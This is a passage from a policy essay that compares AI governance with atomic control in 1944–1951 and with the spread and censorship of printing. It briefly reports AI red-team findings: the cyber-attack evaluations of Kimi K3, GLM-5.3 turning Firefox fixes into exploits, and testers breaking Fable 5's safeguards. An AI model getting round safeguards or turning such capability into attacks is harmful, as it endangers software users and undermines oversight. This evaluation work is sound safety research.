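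Most other measurements put the lag between three and eight months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, or six if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as catching up. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on tests their developers cannot see in advance, and that the leading companies do not always release their best models.

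The lag also depends on the task. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in tests of building web pages and apps. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing institutes, found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

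UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare before criminals can get the same abilities without safeguards. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put a newer open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, so the gap has not clearly kept shrinking.

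Whether a few months is enough depends on the danger. A software company can find and fix many flaws in that time, if its users install the fixes promptly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Half a year would be far too short for the biological threat Amodei described, because a defence might take years.

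A lead of a few months could also matter much more if AI progress sped up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models take about 4.4 months to match closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Closed models' task length doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If it doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 21 times as long. Forethought's scenario, in which the first AGI project outruns everyone else, requires something like this speedup. Short leads today are therefore weak evidence that no project could get far ahead.

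The lag also depends on companies choosing to publish their weights. Moonshot and Amazon did not have to publish theirs, and the lag would grow if they and a few other companies stopped. Frontier training needs so many chips that only a few companies can do it, so governments have a short list of developers to watch, but they would have to step in before the weights are released.

One government can't confine a dangerous technology alone. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Just Security argues that restricting American releases would mainly push users towards Chinese models. English censors had the same problem with Dutch printers, who kept printing what the English would not license.

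## Whether rivals would accept a single authority: atomic energy, 1944 to 1951

If no government can confine a dangerous technology alone, rival governments have to agree to confine it together. The United States tried to reach such an agreement in 1946 by proposing an international atomic authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept the proposal.

### The first warnings

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked for international control before anyone had built a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how he met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating, because he expected an arms race otherwise. He wanted scientists to exchange information freely and countries to have some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain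 who would inspect what, or what would happen to existing bombs.

Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

Other scientists gave similar warnings. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime research, told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by the physicist James Franck and several colleagues on the bomb project in Chicago, argued that secrecy would not protect the United States for long. It also urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on empty land, because a country that used such a weapon without warning would find it hard to persuade others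 that it wanted a ban. The government dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities that August without holding a demonstration first.

International control became official American policy within months of Hiroshima. Stimson had once hoped to trade atomic information for a more liberal government in Moscow. In September 1945 he dropped that condition and proposed an agreement under which the Soviet Union would not develop a bomb, while the United States and Britain would share peaceful atomic technology and promise not to use the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his approaching retirement made it easier for him to back an idealistic policy. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly set up the next month.

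### Why the Acheson-Lilienthal board rejected inspection

The American delegate to the commission would need a plan. A committee under Dean Acheson, the second most senior official at the State Department, asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, supplied most of the physics, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Historians call their plan the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

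Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began with the obvious idea, which was for countries to promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not work, for several reasons:

- Peaceful and military programmes use mostly the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to judge what a country meant to do with the product.
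- One type of enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students.
- Inspectors would need to know as much as the people they inspected, since nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.
- Few capable people would want the work, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Milton had made much the same complaint about licensers of books.
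- Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

The board proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that made bomb material. A country that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, and no one would need to find out what the uranium was for. The board called such a violation a "red light".

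The authority would also do research, including on explosives, so that its staff would know more than anyone trying to deceive them. The board expected research work to attract better people than police work would. Countries and companies would keep the safer activities, such as medical research and some power stations, under licence.

The board admitted that the authority could not defend a plant against the army of the host country. It therefore wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have their own to use. Unlike the sovereign Hobbes described, the authority would have had a monopoly on production but almost no force. If it collapsed, everyone's safety would depend on a balance between states.

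The weakest part of the plan was denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it useless in a bomb. The board conceded that a skilled country could reverse the process, but thought this would take a large effort. Within weeks, so many people had questioned the idea that Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, gathered a group of its scientists to assess it, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Denaturing never worked as the board had hoped, which mattered because the board relied on it to decide which activities were safe enough to leave to individual countries.

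### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the board and rewrote parts of its plan. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power be able to block them.

In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties. Baruch wanted an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The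 United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working and the punishments were in place.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and no international body would own mines or plants. One United Nations committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, but the Security Council veto would still apply.

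Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the next six months as a debate in name only, in which "neither side budged an inch". At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not control Soviet uranium without the Soviet Union's cooperation, so its abstention amounted to a veto. The talks continued without result until 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

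### Who would disarm first

Suppose one farmer has the only gun in a valley and his neighbour is building one in a barn. Both say they would like a sheriff to lock up every gun. If the neighbour opens his barn first, the gun owner will learn how far along the second gun is and can then call off the deal. If the gun owner gives up his weapon first, the neighbour can finish his own in secret. So each may refuse to go first, even if both sincerely want the deal.

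Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to accept inspection before the United States gave up its bombs. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, which would have left it relying on Soviet good faith.

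A common way around this problem is to divide a bargain into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. Both the board and Baruch proposed stages, but stages help most when each side gives up something of similar value at each step. The Soviet Union would have revealed the locations of its mines and plants early and could never have made them secret again, while the United States would have given up its bombs last.

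More stages also give the stronger side more chances to stop. If Soviet leaders had thought the United States was 90% likely to honour each of five stages, given that it had honoured the earlier ones, they would have put the chance of it honouring all five at 59%. They probably trusted the United States far less than that.

The information was also dangerous to reveal. American military planners were struggling to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew little about it, and inspectors would have found many of those targets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

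The original board had not solved this problem either. It also put control of raw materials first, and left open when the United States would stop making bombs. It assured Americans that if the plan collapsed halfway, their country would "at all times be in a favorable position" on atomic weapons. The plan needed this advantage to win support in Washington, but it gave Moscow a good reason to reject the plan.

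The punishments Baruch proposed made the problem worse. The United States and its allies had a majority on the Security Council, and a Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation predicted that any controlling body would be "in reality, probably… American". Without a veto, that majority could lawfully punish the Soviet Union, perhaps even with an atomic attack. Because the United States would give up its bombs last, only it could have carried out such an attack during the transition, and no one could have done the same to it. Hobbes thought agreements had to be enforced, but not by one of the rival parties.

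Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch would gain little by removing the veto, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. They were probably right, but by the same reasoning the veto would have done little to protect the Soviet Union. Baruch had told the public so often that the veto must go that he had left himself little room to compromise.

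### Russell and the case for a threat

A country strong enough to force its rival to accept control does not need the rival's trust. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war while only the United States had the bomb. He thought that two nuclear powers would sooner or later fight a war much worse than either world war. The evidence that he also called for an actual nuclear attack is one listener's memory of a speech. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or American bombers would destroy its atomic plants.

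Such a threat would have been less convincing than Russell supposed. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later. It did not know where many of the plants were, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that a war would have caused millions of Soviet deaths. Even if the Soviet government had signed under threat, it would have had a strong motive to cheat.

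The American public was also tired of war, and many officials thought they had years to spare. Support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, by which time the Soviet Union had the bomb. The two countries never fought the war that Russell expected. This counts against his certainty, but it does not show that the danger was small.

### Why the talks failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. After Hiroshima he committed himself fully to building one, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the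 creation of his own atomic bomb".

But Gromyko also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs. This supports a second explanation, that the United States offered terms designed to keep its advantage. Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Historians largely agree that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a compromise, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. The United States was also sending its soldiers home while the Soviet army stayed in eastern Europe, and the bomb partly made up for the difference in troops. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

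Secrecy contributed to this American confidence. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate depended partly on a secret effort, which he would not discuss, to buy up the world's best uranium ore. Bush, Conant and Leo Szilard expected the Soviets to be much faster, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly. Truman believed Groves, and expecting a long monopoly gave him less reason to bargain it away. The armed forces were also badly informed. In January 1946 one group of planners called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

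American domestic politics made agreement harder. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted the choice. In February 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring turned many people against sharing anything. Scientists who supported international control spent much of that year on a separate fight over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy at home. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

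Secrecy and domestic politics help to explain why the American terms were so hard, but they do not show that Stalin would have accepted easier ones. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks faced so many obstacles that clearer and better-informed policy would not have saved them. In their view, success would have required something very different, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength or much greater fear of an arms race. This seems right, because even the original board wanted an international body to run mines and plants on Soviet soil. But nobody offered Stalin a deal in which the United States gave up its bombs early, and historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

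### The agency that came instead

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons, and proposed an agency to oversee the exchange. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. Summerscales describes it as a weaker version of the authority proposed in 1946, because it checks nuclear material but does not own the industry. By the 1950s geologists had found so much uranium that owning every mine was no longer practical.

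The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed because it would have required the United States to disarm and the Soviet Union to trust that it would. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which later relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, avoided this problem by letting five countries keep their bombs. It set no date for either superpower to disarm, so neither had to go first.

Technology also made verification easier. Satellites, earthquake sensors and air samples let the superpowers learn about each other's weapons without inspecting each other's plants. The Soviet Union could therefore give some reassurance without opening its territory to inspectors, which it had refused to do in 1946.

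The 1946 board saw little hope in inspection, which proved too pessimistic about countries that did not badly want a bomb. But its main claim was about a world in which no country was allowed atomic weapons, and no one has tried to enforce such a ban with inspectors alone.

### Britain's proposal for AI

Some proposals for AI would put a rival in the Soviet Union's position. Under Forethought's plan for a coalition of democracies, China would have to trust a promise of benefits while losing any means of enforcing it. That would give Chinese leaders good reason to race against the project or threaten it.

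Britain has proposed something much milder. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree while Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
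- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. He read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) transcribed the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute reported that companies were using AI to build their next models. It said AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

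The four principles would not require any country to give up a model or hand over a data centre, and they include no authority or punishments. Burnham called them the start of a conversation. They are closer to Bohr's memorandum than to Baruch's plan because, like the memorandum, they call for openness and leave the practical arrangements for later. Every country could accept them on the same day without losing any lead it had, so none would have to go first. But they would do little to stop a government that signed and then cheated.

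The board's doubts about inspection apply to the third principle. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, which would help them keep up with the people they check. The institute also has some of the expertise the board wanted, and its testers broke through Fable 5's safeguards within hours. But inspectors cannot do their job if the company decides what they may reveal, and at the same hearing Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

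The G20 is far from controlling anything. In September 2026 it produced an agreement on productivity, growth and jobs, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026), whose aims countries support voluntarily.

### What has changed since 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe draw several lessons for people who want to control a new technology. Governments may seriously consider proposals that would normally look extreme, and even hard-headed officials may support them, but that support can vanish quickly. Experts can shape a plan if they understand politics as well as physics. Secrecy tends to give the few people with access too much influence. In 1945 it also delayed serious work on a plan until the bomb was public, when officials were busy ending the war and settling the peace.

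They also warn that this is a single case, and that a few accidents could have changed the outcome. They think people should learn more from how the participants reasoned and behaved than from the failure of the talks.

Some features of 1946 are present again. Two great powers distrust each other, many of the people who build the technology are warning about it, and nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly how advanced their best models are. But no event has yet shown everyone what AI can do, as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. Burnham said that AI had probably helped the attackers who struck Britain's work and pensions department in November, and that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported that month than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are serious but not comparable to the destruction of a city.

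A disaster might make governments more willing to act, though perhaps not for long. Ten months after Hiroshima, The Spectator (1946) was already discussing the task of keeping public attention on atomic energy. It asked for "a truce to great speeches" and a close study of the facts.

Controlling AI would be harder than controlling atomic energy in several ways. In 1946 the American government owned every atomic bomb and the factories that made them, whereas private companies build most frontier models. The board could treat any unauthorised uranium mine as a warning, but a data centre would be a less clear sign because thousands of ordinary businesses use them. Baruch expected that a government that seized a plant would take up to a year to make its first bomb. A government that seized a data centre already running a frontier model might be able to use the model the same day.

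Cheating might also bring a larger reward with AI than with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but they see no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being useful. Even a small hidden project could then be worth the risk.

Agreement is easier now in one respect, because the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons in 1946, while the best Chinese open models are only months behind the best American ones. Each country could therefore limit similar projects at the same time, and neither would have to disarm while the other kept everything. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal strength among the conditions that might have saved the 1946 talks. Faster AI research would end this near-equality if it let one country pull far ahead, so governments that want a deal have a reason to negotiate before that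 happens.

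## What happened where printing spread and where it was suppressed

If governments cannot agree to confine a technology, it will probably spread. People who want AI to spread widely expect good results in the end, and LeCun's main evidence for this is the printing press. Researchers have measured some of printing's effects by comparing European cities with and without early presses, and by tracing what happened to authors the Catholic Church banned.

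### Cities with early presses

Printing spread almost freely at first. It was a new trade that no guild's rules covered, and governments hardly regulated it before 1500. Book prices fell by about two thirds in 50 years. But few people could afford a press, because the equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years.

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) compares population growth in 1,811 European cities, 205 of which had a printing press by 1500. Between 1500 and 1600, cities with an early press grew about 20 percentage points more than similar cities without one. They had no clear lead in the century before. Dittmar used population to measure economic growth because few cities have usable income records and because people moved to places that offered good wages.

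However, printers looked for rich backers and plenty of readers, so they may have picked cities that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar dealt with this by using distance from Mainz, Gutenberg's city, as an instrument, which is the statistical term for something that affects who gets a technology but has no other effect on the outcome. Suppose only one blacksmith knows how to build drilling rigs, and his apprentices mostly set up shop in nearby villages. Farms near his forge will get rigs early whether or not their soil is good. If those farms then prosper more than distant ones, the rigs are the likely reason.

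The mix of lead, tin and antimony in metal type was a trade secret for decades, and the first known printed instructions appeared only in 1540. Printers trained in Mainz took the secret with them to other cities, so cities near Mainz were more likely to have a press by 1500. Those cities grew faster than distant ones in the 1500s, though they had not grown noticeably faster in the 1400s.

By this method, an early press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the century. A city that would otherwise have grown from 10,000 people to 12,000 would have reached about 14,500 by Dittmar's lower estimate and 21,400 by his higher one. The higher estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no effect to a final population three times as large.

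Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, questions the use of distance from Mainz to study the effects of printing. Presses had reached more than 120 cities by 1480, so distance from Mainz could hardly have determined which cities had one in 1500. Neighbouring cities also resemble each other in many ways, so distance from almost any place will seem to explain differences between cities. Zhao simulated outcomes that depended entirely on distance from one place and found that distance from a different, randomly chosen place seemed to matter 94% of the time.

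Those simulations left out chance and every other influence, so they probably exaggerate how often real data would mislead. Dittmar had also tried distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. His lower estimate does not depend on Mainz, but it does less to rule out the possibility that printers chose promising cities. In *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini found that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, and they think this is because both machines needed similar skills. Those skills might have helped a town grow even without a press.

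The gains were also uneven. Ports with early presses grew much faster than other ports, but Dittmar detected little benefit from presses in inland cities. He thinks merchants benefited most because printers sold them textbooks on interest, exchange rates and bookkeeping. Much of the benefit stayed near the press because books were heavy and easily ruined by damp, and a journey of about 360 kilometres could add 20% to their price.

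Dittmar's study is fairly good evidence that a city did better with a press than without one, but weaker evidence about how much printing enriched Europe as a whole. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting people from elsewhere, and some of the growth in press cities may have come at the expense of other places. Economists who looked for an effect of printing on the productivity of whole economies have not found one.

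### Presses and the Reformation

Printing also helped weaken the authority of the Catholic Church. In 1517 Martin Luther, a German friar, attacked abuses in the Church in his Ninety-five Theses. By 1520 his publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. The typical pamphlet of the Reformation, the Protestant break with the Church, was about eight pages long. These pamphlets were cheap and easy to hide, and people who could read often read them aloud to those who couldn't.

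Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) also used distance from Mainz and found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. An earlier manuscript of the paper (2012) estimated the effect at 52 points in 1530 and 44 in 1560. Presses seem to have mattered most when Protestant ideas were new, and politics mattered more later.

The main weakness is that, in a simple comparison across Europe, cities with presses were somewhat less likely to become Protestant, though that difference could be due to chance. Presses appear to make Protestantism more likely only after Rubin adjusts for other features of the cities and uses distance from Mainz. He had good reason to adjust, since printers favoured large cities, which differed from small ones in many other ways. But a result that depends so much on adjustments is less secure, and Zhao's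 criticism of the Mainz method applies here too.

Zhao also found that Luther's pamphlets crossed the German lands quickly. When printers near Wittenberg, where Luther lived, and printers more than 400 kilometres away issued the same pamphlet, the distant editions came out only about a month later on average. Merchants also carried pamphlets, so a town without a press could probably get them. A local press may still have made them cheaper and more plentiful.

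The Church did not foresee the danger. According to Rubin, it was one of the early printers' biggest customers and used presses to produce prayer books, crusade propaganda, and indulgences, the certificates of forgiveness that Luther later attacked. People who control a technology's early uses may misjudge whom it will eventually help.

### What censorship achieved and what it cost

Catholic authorities responded with lists of forbidden books. The University of Paris issued the first formal one in 1544, and the pope issued one for the whole Church in 1559. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, matched the sixteenth-century lists with a catalogue of all known books printed in Europe up to 1650. They measured how much printers published each banned author before and after the ban, and compared the change with that for authors who were not banned. A war or a shortage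 of paper would have affected both groups, so a fall among banned authors alone was probably due to the ban.

After the Paris list appeared, the number of books printed from banned authors fell by more than two thirds relative to the number from other authors. Milton was therefore too confident that suppression does not work. But the decline in printing doesn't show how much reading fell, because French readers could still read old copies or buy smuggled ones from abroad, as English readers did.

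The Church's 1559 list of banned writings included about 1,000 works, and more than half of them contained nothing against religion, according to Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2023). The Church banned these because their authors had left the Catholic faith. People who want AI testers to block only a short list of specific dangers have reason to worry, because such a list can easily grow.

Cities that kept printing banned authors attracted more famous people than cities that did not print them. The printing itself may not have attracted them, since a city where the Church had little influence might have both printed forbidden books and drawn independent thinkers for that reason. The 2021 version of the study also found that cities grew faster if they printed more forbidden work, but the 2023 version does not list this among its results, so it deserves little weight.

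In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), Blasutto and de la Croix tried to measure how much censorship harmed scholarship. They collected records of nearly 3,000 published scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions.

| Period | Median publications per published scholar, Italy | Europe as a whole | Britain and Ireland |
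|---|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 53 | 77 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 61 | 146 |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 59 | 210 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 51 | 137 |

Italy's decline began around the time the Church's lists of banned books appeared. In the sixteenth century, the scholars the Church censored had published far more than other scholars, so censorship affected many of Italy's leading authors. That gap later shrank. Italy also suffered plagues and wars, and lost trade as merchants moved to Atlantic routes, so the timing alone does not show that censorship caused the decline.

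To separate the causes, Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model in which each generation of authors learns from the previous generation's books. Printers choose between orthodox and unorthodox books, and censors remove some of the unorthodox ones. The next generation has fewer unorthodox ideas to build on, so a small loss grows over time. In the model, removing 18% of unorthodox books reduced the share of unorthodox authors from 52% to 29% over about two centuries.

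The model implies that without censorship, average output per Italian scholar would have been 43% higher on a logarithmic scale, which is not the same as 43% more books. The fall in Italian incomes had about a quarter as much effect. Half of the loss from censorship came from talented people moving into safe subjects, and the other half from books becoming unavailable.

The 43% figure comes from comparing Italy with a simulated version of it, so it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how authors learn. Counting later editions also makes censored scholars look less productive, since a ban discourages reprints even if the author wrote just as much. Still, other evidence points the same way. In *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Comino, Galasso and Graziano studied Venice, where printers faced little censorship until 1547, and compared printers who had specialised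 in books that offended the Church with those who had not. According to Blasutto and de la Croix, they found that censorship affected how much printers published.

These results support Milton's fear that censors would deprive a country of new truths. They give less support to his alternative of punishing harmful books after publication. The lists named many books already in print, and an author who expects a later ban has much the same reason to choose a safe subject as one who needs a licence.

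### Printing and the religious wars

LeCun himself blames printing for two centuries of religious conflict. The deadliest of the religious wars in Germany, the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, probably killed more than four million people, mostly through hunger and disease. In Germany and the Netherlands, cities with early presses grew more slowly between 1500 and 1800 than cities without them. Dittmar suggests that the wars may have cancelled out the economic benefits of printing there. He treats the wars as partly a result of printing, because it had spread the ideas that people were fighting over.

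Across Europe, the early press cities were only 7 percentage points ahead by 1800, or about 35 points ahead after Dittmar adjusted for other differences between cities. Whether printing's economic benefits lasted therefore depends partly on which comparison one trusts, and on whether one counts the wars as a harm caused by printing.

Rubin's results support the view that presses helped Protestantism spread, but they do not show how much presses contributed to war. Europeans were fighting over religion decades before Gutenberg's press. In the 1420s the followers of Jan Hus, a Bohemian reformer whom the Church had burned for heresy, defeated several crusading armies. But Hus's movement stayed mostly in Bohemia, and Becker and colleagues cite a historian who thinks it failed partly because it had no good way to spread its ideas. Without printing, the later conflict over Protestantism might also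 have stayed regional instead of spreading across the continent.

Rulers also had motives that had little to do with pamphlets. Some princes and city councils wanted the Church's property. Catholic France entered the Thirty Years War on the Protestant side to weaken the Habsburgs, the Catholic dynasty that ruled Austria and Spain. It is reasonable to call printing one cause of the wars, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

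### The witch-hunting manual

One printed book helped spread witch trials. Heinrich Kramer, a German inquisitor, tried to prosecute several women for witchcraft in Innsbruck in 1485, but the case collapsed and the local bishop told him to leave. He then wrote the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), printed by 1487. It argued that witches were a real and growing danger, and told judges how to question, torture and convict them. European courts executed roughly 45,000 people for witchcraft over the next three centuries, most of them women.

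*Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) compared the dates of witch trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679 with the publication dates of witch-hunting manuals. Trials increased after new editions of one manual, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, appeared. A city was also more likely to hold trials if its neighbours had done so. Officials who had not read the manual could therefore learn its methods by copying a court that used them.

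It is hard to show that printing caused witch trials, mainly because printers reprint what sells, so a panic about witches can lead to a new edition as well as the other way round. Printers issued no new editions of the *Malleus* between about 1520 and 1574, but large trials had already resumed in south-western Germany in the 1560s. Alpine courts had also tried many people for witchcraft in the 1420s and 1430s, before printing. Some historians attribute the trials to bad harvests in unusually cold decades. The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ argued in 2018 that Catholics and Protestants used the trials to compete for followers by showing how hard they fought the devil. If they are right, printing may have contributed indirectly, by helping to create the religious divide.

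Printing also spread the case against the trials. In 1563 the physician Johann Weyer published a long attack on them, arguing that many supposed witches were ill or deluded. The truth eventually won, as Milton would have expected, but only after most of the victims had died. The worst decades of the persecution came after Weyer's book, and Europe's last legal execution for witchcraft is usually dated to 1782.

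### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

LeCun's other historical example is the Ottoman Empire's supposed ban on printing in Arabic. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the ban lasted 200 years and did not apply to printing in Latin or Hebrew. A minister from the United Arab Emirates had told him that the ban was meant to protect a powerful guild of calligraphers, which would make the case much like that of the London printers' guild.

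Nobody has found the two decrees that are usually said to have banned printing in the Ottoman Empire, one issued by Sultan Bayezid II in 1485 and a renewal by his son Selim I in 1515. The historian Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), traced the claim to European writers. One of the earliest was the French traveller André Thevet, who wrote in 1584, about a century after the first supposed decree. Later authors repeated the story without finding Ottoman evidence for it.

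The surviving documents do not fit a general ban on printing well. In 1588 Sultan Murad III ordered officials to let European merchants sell printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. In 1727 Ahmed III gave Ibrahim Müteferrika, an official of Hungarian origin, permission to print in Istanbul in Arabic script. Jewish refugees from Spain had been printing there in Hebrew since the 1490s, and Christians in Aleppo had printed in Arabic from 1706.

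Ottoman printers still faced restrictions. Müteferrika sought the sultan's permission to print, which covered subjects such as history, science and language but not religion. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argued in 2012 that sultans relied on religious scholars to make their rule seem legitimate, and that mass printing would have weakened those scholars' control over knowledge. A ruler in that position could discourage printing without formally banning it.

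Copying by hand also had practical advantages. Arabic letters join together and change shape according to their place in a word, so a printer needed several hundred pieces of type to imitate good handwriting. The empire had many skilled copyists, and readers valued their work. Müteferrika printed only 17 works, and some of his stock was still unsold when he died in the 1740s. Printing in Arabic script became common only in the nineteenth century, helped by lithography, which can reproduce a handwritten page without metal type.

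Historians have also become less sure that print was much superior to manuscripts in Europe. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in a 1979 book that print had transformed European culture. Adrian Johns replied that early printed books were no more reliable or standardised than manuscripts. Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns discredited Eisenstein's argument.

If Ottoman readers did not much want printed books, the empire's history cannot show how much a ban would have harmed them. Even if officials held printing back, the empire differed from western Europe in its trade, wars, schools and laws, and any of these could explain why it later fell behind. The Italian evidence supports LeCun's view better, because the bans there certainly existed and researchers can compare authors who were affected by them with authors who were not.

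### Why the speed of harm matters

The *Malleus* could lead to an execution only if a judge believed it and witnesses, jailers and an executioner cooperated. Any of them might refuse, as the bishop who sent Kramer away from Innsbruck had. The worst panics killed hundreds of people in one territory over several years, which gave rulers elsewhere time to see what was happening and keep their own courts under control.

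Europe also had time to adapt to religious division, though it did so slowly and with terrible suffering. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years War, came 131 years after Luther's theses. By then many rulers, whose countries had survived the conflict, had learned to tolerate neighbours of another faith, if not always subjects of one.

Advocates of spreading AI widely can fairly cite the growth of cities with printing presses and the decline of Italian scholarship. Both suggest that keeping a useful technology from people can do them great harm. But the growth took a century, and the same century brought wars and witch trials that printing had probably made worse. Someone who lived through the worst of these would have had little reason to think printing had been worthwhile.

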